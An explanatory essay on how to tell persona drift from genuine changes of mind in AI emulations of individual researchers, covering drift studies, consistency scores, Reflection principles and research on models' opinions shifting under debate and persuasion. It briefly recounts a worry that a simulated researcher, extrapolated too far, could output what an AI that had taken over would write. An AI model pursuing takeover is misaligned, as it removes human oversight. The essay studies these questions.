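# How to tell persona drift from a genuine change of mind in a simulated researcher

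## What persona drift and a change of mind look like in a simulated researcher

A simulated researcher is an AI system that imitates one real researcher. A user gives it a research question, and it returns what that person would plausibly write, try or conclude. The real person is the *original*, and the system is the *emulation*. Today's emulations run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They reproduce what a person writes and contain no copy of her brain.

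If a simulated researcher works on its own for months, its stated views may change. Some of that change may be *persona drift*, in which the emulation moves away from what the original researcher would think or do in the same situation with the same evidence. Some may be a *change of mind*, a revision the original would also have made, given the same evidence and experience. Drift is a fault, but an emulation that never changed its mind would be a poor copy of a working scientist.

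### How people build an emulation

The simplest method is prompting, in which the operator gives the model the person's writings and an instruction to answer as that person. *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a forum post about a well-known writer on AI risk, describes this as relatively easy with a top model and a clever prompt.

*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a more elaborate version built from a scientist's publications. One store holds the papers in searchable pieces, and another holds period-by-period summaries of how her interests and methods shifted. The system also keeps a graph of her main concepts and the links between them, along with a description of how she reasons and writes. To answer a question, the system loads the graph and the description, finds the relevant period of her career, uses that period to guide its search for passages, and gives everything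 to the model. The emulation therefore has a useful record of how she changed her mind in the past, but this does not guarantee that it will make the next change as she would.

The other common method is fine-tuning, in which the operator trains the model further on the person's own text. The imitation is then stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and no longer depends only on the input. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on authors' entire works. Fine-tuning seems to copy style better than prompting does. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), expert readers tended to rate prompted text low for quality when they rated it low for fidelity to the author's style (a correlation of 0.64). The correlation fell to 0.39 for fine-tuned text. The paper attributes the drop to machine clichés, which the experts noticed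 in the prompted text and many of which fine-tuning removes. Prompting remains unreliable with newer models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared individual authors' reviews with imitations by GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, and found limited convergence on the target style. Some of the apparent success may have come from models reusing sentences from the examples.

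Simulating a person's judgment is harder than simulating how they sound, and the results are modest. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites simulations, built from two-hour interviews and surveys, that matched people's answers to a standard social survey 72.8% of the time. That is fairly good, since the people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. In *Who are you?* (2026), twins built from more than 500 survey answers per person did worse, with a correlation of only 0.20 between twin and person across 164 outcomes. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with rich personal data reached an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins that had only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers.

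*MirrorMind* tested whether its system could pick which of ten candidate papers a scientist had written next, using a sample of 200 scientists. The system was right 49% of the time with one underlying model and 52% with another. Without the memory system, the same models were right 37% and 42% of the time, and chance is 10%. Much of the success therefore came from the fact that people tend to keep working on the same topics. Both models were small, and a larger one might do better.

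These errors are problems of fidelity to the original rather than drift, because the emulation has them from the first day of a run.

### Why anyone would run many of them for months

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, examines a proposal to simulate a group of alignment researchers and let them solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He ranks it as the best of what he calls the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". The simulated group should do no worse than the real researchers would have done, and it could work faster than real time. Imitation is also a simple training target, and a system that achieves it is about as well aligned as the people it copies. Wentworth sets aside the risk that training gives the model some other internal aim. The Yudkowsky post describes a larger version of the plan, in which teams of hundreds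 of virtual researchers would also test new models.

Wentworth has serious doubts of his own. Ideally, someone would copy the researchers' minds into a stable, research-friendly environment and leave them there for a long time. People usually have in mind prompting a language model for, say, a Wentworth post from 2050. To answer usefully, the model has to extrapolate well beyond its training data. If it goes too far, it may correctly predict that an AI has taken over by 2050, and return what that AI would write under Wentworth's name. Nobody knows how wide the usable range is between too little extrapolation and too much. He advises asking for work from the near future and reading it before asking for more. A commenter under his post suggests repeatedly restarting the simulated researcher at the same date, with written notes of all previous work but no memory of it, and occasionally asking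 the real researcher whether the predictions are still on track.

Wentworth also considers the possibility that he will become an old researcher who repeats himself for decades. A model could then predict him easily, but there would be no point in doing so. People who want emulated researchers want results and opinions that the originals have not yet reached. They therefore need the emulation's views to change, and to change on questions where the original has produced nothing to compare them with.

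Sceptics reply that a model tuned to sound like a person still makes things up, gets distracted and does not learn from experience, as is ordinary for language models, so a copy of a first-rate researcher has her writing style but is no different from other models at research. One commenter under the Yudkowsky post often asks models to criticise drafts in Yudkowsky's voice and finds that the answers lack his unusual insight. The complaints about making things up and getting distracted weaken as models improve. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) sets out a more principled form of the complaint about learning.

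Byrnes gives the example of a language model that can imitate a typical person, Joe, both as he is today and as he would be after a month of introductory category theory, a subject covered in its training data. He argues that the model cannot imitate the process by which Joe learned, at least not in a way that would carry over to years of work in a field that nobody has written about yet. Years of learning change the brain's equivalent of weights, but the model's weights stay frozen once training ends, so it has to reproduce the effect of millions of learning steps using only its temporary internal activity.

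One commenter objects that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, and that further training could teach it to write good ones. Byrnes answers that notes help only a reader who already has the concepts. He proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks and seeing whether it can build on them. He predicts that the model would fail, but acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment.

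The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for some changes of view than for others. A researcher can lower a probability after a failed experiment without forming any new concepts, and Byrnes's argument does not rule out a language model doing that well. If he is right, the simulation will have trouble where the original researcher would have formed a new way of thinking about her subject.

### Evidence that drift happens

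The usual definition of persona drift is simpler than the one above. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes it as a model's behaviour gradually diverging from its assigned role. The paper also reviews possible causes. The most common suggestion is that the instruction describing the role loses influence as a conversation grows, because it makes up a smaller share of the text in front of the model.

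The most careful demonstration is *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025). The team gave language models eight fictional characters to play, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000, and kept each dialogue going for more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life and opinions. The others were ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The team also ran every dialogue with no character assigned, as a baseline.

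They then cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first message to after the last, and asked the model the same test questions at every point. This separates the effect of the dialogue's length from that of the question. A second language model scored most of the answers. One author checked 250 of its ratings by hand and found substantial agreement, though much less on the quality of answers to general requests.

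The seven models were Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen 3 (4B and 30B), Llama-Nemotron (8B and 49B), and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where B stands for billions of weights. All are from the 2025 generation and well behind current models.

Fidelity fell on every measure the team used: knowledge of the character's background, style, staying in character, personality traits, and answers to questions about the role. Within the dialogues, it fell faster when the model was carrying out tasks than when it was giving interviews, which is a problem for an emulation built to do work. The models had not run out of context, since even the longest dialogues were well below their limits.

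The most useful finding is that as the characters' personality scores moved away from their true values, they moved towards the scores of the same model with no character assigned. The team also counted the word patterns that distinguished in-character answers from baseline answers, and found 41% fewer by the last round. This suggests that the models drifted back towards the *default persona*, the character and opinions that a model shows when it imitates nobody in particular, rather than becoming erratic. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly.

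Luz de Araujo and colleagues list fictional characters, artificial dialogues and an AI judge as limits of their study. They also set up every character by prompt, so the study doesn't show how fast a fine-tuned emulation would drift. Later work suggests that drift persists in models released after 2025. *ContextEcho* (2026) found a sizeable drift gap in 17 of 23 frontier models during long coding sessions. An emulation that works alone may be even more prone to drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the view that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most.

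### Why the two look alike

In the study, any lasting movement away from the character counted as drift, because a shortbread recipe gives a vampire no reason to revise his opinions. But a lasting change in a simulated researcher isn't necessarily drift, since anything in a research run might give the researcher good reason to change their mind.

Persona drift and a genuine change of mind look the same from outside. The emulation gives one answer in month one and another in month six, with reasons for the new one. Those reasons are weak evidence, since a language model can write a fluent justification for either answer. Timing does not help much either, because a longer run gives the emulation both more to learn from and more opportunity to drift. New papers and results reach the emulation as text, and if its persona is set by a prompt, the same text that could change its mind also crowds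 out the persona.

*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction for assistants that remember a user's preferences. An assistant contributes to drift when it lets a passing remark overwrite a well-established preference, but it may appropriately revise that preference on adequate evidence. The user of such an assistant knows her own preferences and can correct the assistant. In the case of a simulated researcher, the person being emulated may never have seen the evidence that the emulation has worked with for months, and may have no settled view of it to report.

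### An invented case

In this invented case, a fictional researcher named Ines Kolb works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. She has a method for searching a model's internal activity for signs of deception. A laboratory builds an emulation of her from her papers and notes. The emulation works on this method for six months, and it can read new papers and run experiments.

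The emulation's probability for the statement "this method will detect deception in models" falls from 0.80 at the start to 0.35 at the end. Its reports were at first as blunt as Kolb's but have become blander. It has also adopted an experimental method that Kolb has never used.

One reading is that the emulation learned from experiments that went badly, lowering its confidence as Kolb would have done and adopting a better way of testing the question. The other is that it has drifted back towards the default persona, which hedges about most research methods, writes in an even tone and chooses the most common experimental design in the literature. The bland prose slightly favours the second reading, because results about deception give no reason to write more blandly. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an emulation could stop writing like Kolb while keeping her judgement.

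The fall may also be part drift and part change of mind, so it is useful to ask how much of it the real Kolb would have shared. Suppose the same six months of evidence would have moved her from 0.80 to 0.55. Then 0.25 of the simulated Kolb's fall to 0.35 is a change of mind and the remaining 0.20 is drift. If the real Kolb would also have ended at 0.35, the whole fall is a change of mind. The laboratory cannot simply look up where she would have ended, because she spent those six months on something else.

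## Choosing the standard: what the real researcher would have concluded

Dividing the fall in Kolb's case into 0.25 from a change of mind and 0.20 from drift means using Kolb herself as the standard. The laboratory could use other standards, and some would lead to a different conclusion.

Under the standard of *fidelity*, a change is sound if the original researcher would have reached the same view from the same evidence. Under *process*, it is sound if it came about in a way the original would accept as reasoning. Kolb would accept lowering a probability because an experiment failed, but not because the instruction that describes her had lost its influence on the model. Under *correctness*, a change is sound if the evidence supports the new view, no matter whose view it is.

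An emulation can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the default persona is sceptical about deception detectors, and the emulation's credence drifts from 0.80 to 0.55 without taking any of the results into account. It has reached the conclusion Kolb would have reached, but by luck, and it will probably not match her answer to the next question. An emulation can also argue in a way Kolb would respect but reach a different conclusion, because it started with a different estimate of how often such methods work.

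Persona drift is by definition a failure of fidelity to the real researcher, whether or not the simulation's new conclusion is correct. How the simulation changed its mind matters mainly as evidence of fidelity, because a change reached through reasoning Kolb would recognise is more likely to be one she would have made.

### Where fidelity and correctness disagree

In every cell of this table, the emulation has changed its view.

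| | The evidence supports the new view | The evidence does not support the new view |
|---|---|---|
| **Kolb would have changed too** | *Learning.* Her method fails in four careful experiments, and the emulation lowers its probability as she would. | *Shared mistake.* Kolb has a weakness for elegant theories. The emulation accepts an elegant paper with poor data, as she would. |
| **Kolb would not have changed** | *Drift to a better view.* Kolb has defended her favourite dataset for ten years and would explain away any fault in it. The emulation accepts solid evidence of a fault. | *Drift to a worse view.* After months of routine coding and no relevant results, the emulation loses confidence in the method. |

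The dataset case is the hardest to accept. If Kolb is stubborn about her dataset, a faithful emulation must be equally stubborn about it. The laboratory can try to build a more open-minded researcher if it prefers one, but that system will no longer show what Kolb would do. Stubbornness may also be useful. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) raises the possibility that a discipline advances best when individual scientists believe hypotheses without sufficient evidence.

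The same applies to mistakes the emulation shares with Kolb. If the laboratory persuades its emulation to reject the elegant paper, the emulation's beliefs about the world become more accurate, but it represents Kolb less accurately.

### Drift as a distance between distributions

If the real Kolb could live through the same six months twice, she would probably end at a different number. She might read the papers in a different order, or discuss a bad result with a different colleague. Even without new evidence, her answers would vary a little, as people's answers did when they retook the social survey after two weeks. Two perfect copies of Kolb would therefore diverge by chance, without either having drifted. An emulation's answers also vary between runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

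What Kolb "would have concluded" is therefore a distribution, a range of views with some more likely than others. Let E stand for the evidence that the emulation has met by time t. Let P(v | E) be the probability that the original would hold view v after meeting E, and let Q(v | E) be the probability that the emulation holds v at that time. The distance between them is

D(t) = d( Q(· | E), P(· | E) ),

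where d is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the views are themselves probabilities, a convenient choice is the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the answers in one distribution to turn it into the other. The distance on the first day, D(0), is the copy's initial error, and drift is the growth in distance after that.

Suppose that copies of Kolb would end at 0.45, 0.55 or 0.65 with equal chance, and that runs of the emulation end at 0.25, 0.35 or 0.45, also with equal chance. Shifting each of the emulation's answers up by 0.20 gives Kolb's distribution, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.20. A single run that ended at 0.45 would prove little, because both distributions include that value.

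Comparing averages would not be enough. Kolb might either abandon a method or commit to it, so that half her copies would end at 0.20 and half at 0.90. An emulation that always ended at 0.55 would match their average but differ from every copy by 0.35.

The distance can also grow when the emulation's view doesn't change. If the evidence would have moved Kolb from 0.80 to 0.55 and the emulation stays at 0.80, it is now 0.25 away from where she would be.

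Both distributions depend on the same E, the *evidence package*. It should contain the papers, results and arguments that the emulation met, but not the emulation's own commentary on them, because a drifted emulation may have written that commentary. The distance between the distributions doesn't detect drift in which evidence the emulation gathers. A drifted emulation may choose experiments that Kolb would never have run, then respond to the results exactly as she would. The distance will be zero, although the real Kolb would have spent the six months learning something else. Whether she would have gathered that evidence needs a separate check.

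### When to trust a later self

Philosophers have long discussed a related question: when should a person defer to the opinions that she will hold later? Bas van Fraassen gave a strict answer in 1984 with a principle called Reflection. Write Cr₀ for a person's present credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) and Cr₁ for her later ones. For any claim A, Reflection requires that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

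A researcher's present credence in A, supposing that she will later believe A to degree r, should be r. So her present credence should equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If Kolb thinks she is equally likely to end at 0.90 or 0.70, she should be at 0.80 today.

Van Fraassen's original argument was about betting. Suppose Kolb thinks there is an even chance that her credence in her method will fall to 0.35, but that even if it does, the method has a 0.60 probability of working. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the method works, and he agrees to cancel the sale and refund her if her credence doesn't fall to 0.35. If it does fall, he buys the ticket back for 35 cents, which she now considers a fair price, and she has lost 25 cents. He also offers her a bet of 12.5 cents at even odds that her credence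 will fall. She wins this bet only if she loses on the ticket, so she ends up 12.5 cents poorer whether or not her credence falls.

The argument is controversial. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that it fails without dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, a person can violate Reflection and not expose herself to a sure loss, provided that her credences obey the laws of probability and she updates by *conditionalization*. She conditionalizes if, after learning E, she gives A the credence she previously gave it on the supposition of E.

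Later, in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen stopped relying on bets and defended a weaker principle, that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. His example is a weather forecaster who, at six in the evening, announces a 50% chance of rain, even though his own procedures guarantee that the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. We can see that the procedures are flawed without considering bets. An emulation would have a similar flaw if every long run ended with far less confidence in Kolb's method, however the experiments turned out.

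### Which exceptions resemble drift

Reflection is bad advice if the later self is in a worse position to judge. Spohn (2023) lists forgetting, tiredness, brainwashing, drugs and prejudice as possible causes. In a well-known example by David Christensen, you know that you will take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Your future confidence is no reason to believe now that you can fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti tonight, but you will later forget this and remember only that you eat it for 10% of your dinners. Your credence that you had spaghetti tonight will then be 0.10, but that is no reason to lower it now.

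Briggs sorts these and other counterexamples into six types. The table sets a possible counterpart in an emulation beside each.

| Exception | Example | Counterpart in an emulation | Does it resemble drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future irrationality | The flying drug | The default persona's opinions replace Kolb's, whatever the results | Yes |
| Memory loss | The spaghetti dinner | Early results drop out of the input, and the emulation falls back on how often such methods fail | Yes, unless Kolb would have forgotten them too |
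| Apparent memory loss | You will have true memories of a journey but good reason to suspect that someone planted them | The emulation has accurate notes but cannot tell whether a faulty summary has altered them | Yes, if Kolb would have trusted her own records |
| Future misleading evidence | An eloquent magician will convince you that he knows how a coin landed | A persuasive but weak paper wins the emulation over | Only if Kolb would have seen through it |
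| Current misleading evidence | A small-town scientist expects to find good reasons to doubt her discovery within three months | Careful experiments undo an early success | No |
| Changed standards | A university whose professors think people may choose what to believe will probably make you a theist | The emulation comes to judge experiments by new rules | Only if Kolb would have rejected the new rules |

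Briggs thinks that Reflection holds when a person is certain that she will update by conditionalization and that whatever she comes to accept as evidence will be true. The cases of the drug and the forgotten dinner violate these conditions. If the evidence she expects is true and not misleading, the small-town scientist meets them and should defer to her later doubts. Kolb's case may be like hers. Even a large fall from 0.80 can result from good experiments correcting a lucky start.

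The university example is the closest to the problem of telling drift from learning. Briggs points out that you could see the university as an education, a trap, or some of both. A graduate will approve of her new standards in either case. The simulated Kolb will likewise defend its new experimental method whether it learned the method or drifted into it, so its approval doesn't show which happened. It is more useful to ask whether Kolb, as she was at the start, would have accepted the steps that led to the new method.

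Few people can be certain that they will reason well, so Briggs also gives a version of Reflection with a correction:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D_r.

Here D_r is the amount by which the person expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will support. In the magician example, you are 90% sure that he knows how the coin landed, and if he is guessing he still has an even chance of being right, so your credence in heads after he reports heads should be 0.95. He will instead make you certain, so D_r is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. With an expected error of 0.20 on the low side, the simulated Kolb's final credence of 0.35 has a D_r of −0.20 and a corrected value of 0.55.

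D_r is an average, so it can be close to zero when large errors in both directions cancel out. A small correction therefore does not show that an emulation is reliable.

Briggs's formula compares the later opinion with what the earlier self thinks the evidence supports. Fidelity requires a comparison with what Kolb would conclude, bad habits included. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) gives a closer match in its rule for deferring to a "guru", an advisor whose judgment you trust completely. You should believe what you expect the guru would believe if she had your extra evidence. The laboratory has six months of evidence that Kolb lacks, and it wants her judgment on it. It can use the same comparison without treating her as a guru.

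### Objections to using the original as the standard

Kolb has never seen the experiments. A critic could say that there is no fact about what she would conclude from them, so the emulation has nothing to drift from.

Kolb's conclusion may well depend on chance, so the laboratory should use a wide distribution. There may be no fact about whether she would have ended at 0.50 or 0.60, but it can still be true that she would not have fallen to 0.05 after one ambiguous result, or lost faith in her method because she had spent a month writing code. The laboratory should also distinguish this chance variation from its own ignorance about her. It can reduce its ignorance by reading more of her work or asking her directly, but her conclusions would still vary by chance.

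The objection is harder to answer for problems far from anything Kolb has worked on. After several years in a field that did not exist when the laboratory built the emulation, she might have reached almost any conclusion, so nearly every view would count as faithful. The laboratory would then have to ask whether she would have accepted each step the emulation took. This is often easier to judge, because a single step may resemble something she has done before, but it is a weaker safeguard, because a long series of acceptable steps can lead to a view she would have rejected.

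Another critic may grant that there is a fact about Kolb's view but doubt that her disagreement would matter if the evidence favours the emulation's new view. If the laboratory only wants to know whether the method detects deception, the critic is right, and it should take the better answer. In the dataset case, the laboratory would be foolish to discard a sound criticism because Kolb would have ignored it.

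But the laboratory often cannot tell which view the evidence favours. It runs the emulation on open questions for help in judging them. It trusts the answers because Kolb has a record of good judgment and the emulation judges as she does. Once the emulation has drifted, her record is no longer a reason to trust it. If it has drifted to the default persona, the laboratory could have got the same opinion from the underlying model without running the emulation. If a laboratory emulates twenty researchers and all the emulations drift towards the same default, their agreement will look like twenty independent judgments when it is closer to one. Correctness is also little help in judging changes in aims or values, because evidence alone does not settle what Kolb should care about.

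The laboratory should judge separately whether a view is worth keeping and whether it is Kolb's. If the view is worth keeping but isn't hers, the laboratory should keep it without attributing it to her.

### Can a language model revise its beliefs rationally?

Saying that an emulation changed its mind may assume too much about language models. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that the norms for revising beliefs do not yet apply to many of these models.

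Their argument starts from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. In a model that has only learned to predict text, the function of internal states is to match the training data, so a false state that improved the predictions would not be defective. Such states are therefore not beliefs, even if they represent the world. Further training that rewards truthfulness can give a model's states truth as an aim, and they may then count as beliefs. If they do, norms of coherence apply, such as the norm against believing both a claim and its negation.

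Hofweber and colleagues also propose measuring a model's credence in a claim by asking it whether the claim is true, then dividing the probability of an affirmative answer by the combined probability of an affirmative or a negative one. If a model gives 0.42 to affirmative answers, 0.18 to negative answers and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. The measure relies on the model's answers, so it does not work for a model that can lie. In an emulation, it would measure the view that the model attributes to Kolb, which is what is needed to judge drift.

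Revising beliefs over time is different, because conditionalization requires evidence. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others through direct communication. Language models by themselves do not perceive anything, and Hofweber and colleagues find it unclear what would count as evidence for them. The belief changes that Hofweber and colleagues discuss come from fine-tuning or directly editing the model. They regard these as modifications from outside, to which the question of rational revision does not directly apply.

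This reasoning is less convincing for an agent that reads experimental results. If the simulated Kolb designs a test, runs it and reads the output, that output is evidence about the world, because it would have been different had the method worked. Human scientists also get much of their evidence by reading instruments and other people's papers. And the agent's answers can change as it reads, without any change to its weights. None of this shows that the agent responds well to the evidence.

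Their point about aims is more troublesome. An emulation is meant to match Kolb, so by the same reasoning its states are defective when they differ from hers, even if they are true. In that case, they might not be beliefs at all. One could reply that the underlying model learned to aim at truth before it took on the role, but it is unclear whether it keeps that aim while playing the role.

Fidelity does not depend on whether the model believes anything. The laboratory judges it by comparing what the emulation says with what Kolb would say, and Kolb certainly has beliefs. The process standard also requires the emulation's answers to depend on the results as hers would. The laboratory can investigate this by changing the results and seeing whether the answers change, again without deciding whether the model has beliefs. If the laboratory fine-tunes the emulation halfway through the run on text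 that asserts the new view, the answers may change with no reasoning behind them. That change would fail the process standard even if Kolb would have agreed with the new answers.

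## Why consistency scores count learning as failure

The laboratory cannot look up what Kolb would have concluded, but it can easily compare the emulation with its own past. Many published measures of persona drift are *consistency scores*, which rate an emulation by how closely its present answers match its earlier answers or its starting description. A program can compute them after every message, without any input from the original researcher. But they compare the emulation with its starting point rather than with what the original would think now, so they count every change as a fault, including changes the original would have made.

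### How the scores work

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, generate conversations between two language models, one of which plays a person with an assigned persona. Before the conversation starts, they ask this model what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it at this stage of life. They repeat the questions during the conversation, in a separate call so that the answers don't become part of the dialogue. An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the answer at turn t and v(A) is the vector for an answer, then

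Drift(t) = 1 − cos( v(A₀), v(Aₜ) ).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Identical answers therefore have a drift of 0.

The laboratory could use the same formula with a question about Kolb's method. After six months the emulation would give a different probability and different reasons, in blander prose, and the formula would combine all three changes into one number. That number could rise because of the prose alone, and it might rise very little if the emulation reversed its view in nearly the same words.

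Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, use a second language model as a judge. Let J(x, y) be 1 if the judge finds y consistent with x, and 0 if it finds a contradiction. For a persona description B and a simulated person's lines r₁ to r_T, they define three scores:

- *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that agree with the description: (1/T) Σₜ J(B, rₜ).
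- *Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines, after the first, that contradict no earlier line: (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), where i runs over the lines before t.
- *Q&A consistency* uses K multiple-choice questions that the judge writes from the description, together with the correct answers. It is the share of the simulated person's answers that match, averaged over the conversation: (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ), where aₖ is the correct answer to question k and âₜₖ is the answer given at turn t.

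If Kolb's expectation that her method will work is in the description, two of these scores will penalize any departure from that opinion, at any point in the run. The judge for prompt-to-line consistency gets each line without the surrounding conversation, so its input leaves out the four experiments that failed just before the emulation changed its mind.

Line-to-line consistency gives the emulation a lower score the earlier it learns something that changes its mind. Suppose it gives its opinion of the method in 100 lines and changes its mind at line 51. Each of the last 50 lines contradicts an earlier one, so the score is 49/99, or 0.49. If it had learned the same thing at line 11, the score would be 9/99, or 0.09. A judge might count a line that explains the revision as consistent, but it isn't instructed to.

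The simplest score is the share of answers that differ before and after a task. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, mostly with questions that have two possible answers. A two-way answer hides the size of a change. If the simulated Kolb had to answer yes or no on whether her method will work, the score would miss a fall in her confidence from 0.80 to 0.55 but count a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a complete change.

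### A test with a known answer

A laboratory can check a score by trying it on a case where the right answer is known. Suppose Kolb once gave a claim about neural networks a probability of 0.80, then lowered it to 0.40 after reading a certain set of papers. The laboratory builds three copies of her as she was before reading them and gives each copy the same papers. The first copy is frozen and stays at 0.80. The second drifts towards the default persona and ends at 0.65. The third is faithful and ends at 0.40. The laboratory scores each copy as 1 minus the distance it moved from 0.80.

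| Copy | Final probability | Consistency score | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Drifting | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Faithful | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The score ranks the copies in exactly the wrong order, and it would do the same for any copies that end between Kolb's old view and her new one. For those copies, the real error equals the score minus 0.60, so any increase in the score means an equal increase in error.

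The score does better with a copy that overshoots. A copy that ended at 0.20 would have an error of 0.20 and a score of 0.40. This correctly ranks it below the faithful copy, but wrongly ranks it below the drifting and frozen copies, which are both further from Kolb.

If Kolb had read the papers and stayed at 0.80, the score would have ranked every copy correctly. A consistency score therefore assumes that the original researcher would not have changed her mind. An operator who doesn't know whether she would have cannot tell from the score which copy simulates her accurately.

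### What changed when models debated and read

The study by Geng and colleagues is the published work closest to the problem of a long research run, because it measures how a model's opinions change after it argues, reads or does research. The models played no persona, so any opinions that changed were their own defaults.

In the study, a model answers a set of questions, carries out a task, and then answers the same questions again. The text of the task stays in the model's context, so the model can see it when it answers the second time.

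In two of the tasks, one model tried to change another's mind. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would accept and another would refuse on safety grounds. In the debates, each model defended its own side. In the persuasion task, one model spent up to ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a set technique, such as giving facts or appealing to values.

In one of the other two tasks, the model read a long political text, cut off at 80,000 words. In the other, it searched the web for material about that text and wrote a report. Nobody tried to persuade it in either task. Half of the 14 texts were conservative and half were progressive, and the questions covered 51 political issues, such as gun control and rent control.

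The team also measured opinions through actions by giving the model a practical task in which each choice implied a position. The table gives the percentage of stated views that changed, then the percentage of actions. The persuasion figures are for a persuader that relied on facts and data. All six models date from 2025.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
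| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

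Argument had a much larger effect than reading, though the comparison is loose because the two pairs of tasks used different questions. In every model, research changed fewer stated views than reading did. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents save short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. The effect of reading also varied widely between texts. Grok 4 changed 51.0% of its answers after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* but only 13.7% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Stated views generally moved towards the politics of the text. They moved further after conservative texts, probably because the models started out fairly progressive and had more room to move that way.

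The results also depend on how one measures a shift. Among the five persuasion techniques, GPT-5 changed sides most often in response to information and least often in response to appeals to values (60.8%). When GPT-5 instead rated its agreement from 0 to 100, the order was reversed, and its rating moved 35.6 points under appeals to values and 29.4 under information.

Stated views and actions often changed at different rates. After research, GPT-5 changed almost none of its stated views but about a tenth of its actions. DeepSeek's stated views changed nearly twice as often as its actions after a debate, while Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views. Some of this gap may come from how the team inferred opinions from actions. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and turned away an applicant who lacked a required visa. The judge counted this as support for stricter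 immigration controls, but an official who favoured looser controls might have done the same.

### Why the study cannot separate learning from drift

Geng and colleagues present the shifts as a hidden risk that makes a model's opinions unreliable. Some of the shifts surely do. But a model should change its mind when it hears a good argument against its view, and the study's design can't distinguish those cases from the rest. The team told the models that wrote the moral dilemmas to "avoid an obviously correct answer". This makes sense for a study of how easily opinions move, but it leaves no right answer to compare the new opinion with. The political questions have the same problem because they depend partly on values.

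One experiment by Geng and colleagues comes close to testing whether a model has changed its mind. For each political issue, they removed from a text up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to that issue. If a model had changed its mind because of what the text said about the issue, the shift should have shrunk. Grok 4's shift after conservative texts stayed at 90.0% with 200 sentences removed, while its shift after progressive texts fell from 70.0% to 53.4%. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from a text's general framing, not from specific information about the issue.

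That would look more like drift than learning, but the evidence is mixed. Geng and colleagues also gave the models only the relevant sentences. For Grok 4, this was nearly, and sometimes equally, as effective as giving it the whole book, with shifts of 76.7% to 90.0% for conservative texts and 63.3% to 73.3% for progressive ones. So the relevant sentences seem to have been sufficient, though not necessary. A book can also give a reader good reasons to change her mind about rent control without mentioning rent, for example by arguing that governments usually predict the effects of their policies badly. Geng and colleagues note that similarity in meaning is a crude guide to which passages matter.

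Their statistical tests also use the wrong baseline, since they check whether the shifts are greater than zero. A model's answers vary between runs anyway, so the tests should compare the shifts with the *noise floor*, the amount the answers vary when the same question is repeated.

In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such a baseline to study personality. They gave 100 invented personas a standard questionnaire, put each persona through a life event such as a promotion or a divorce, and gave the questionnaire again. They measured the noise floor with a retest that had no event. They then compared the direction of each change with studies of real people, who tend, for instance, to become more conscientious after a promotion. This calculation excludes personas that didn't change, so a persona gets no credit for staying the same.

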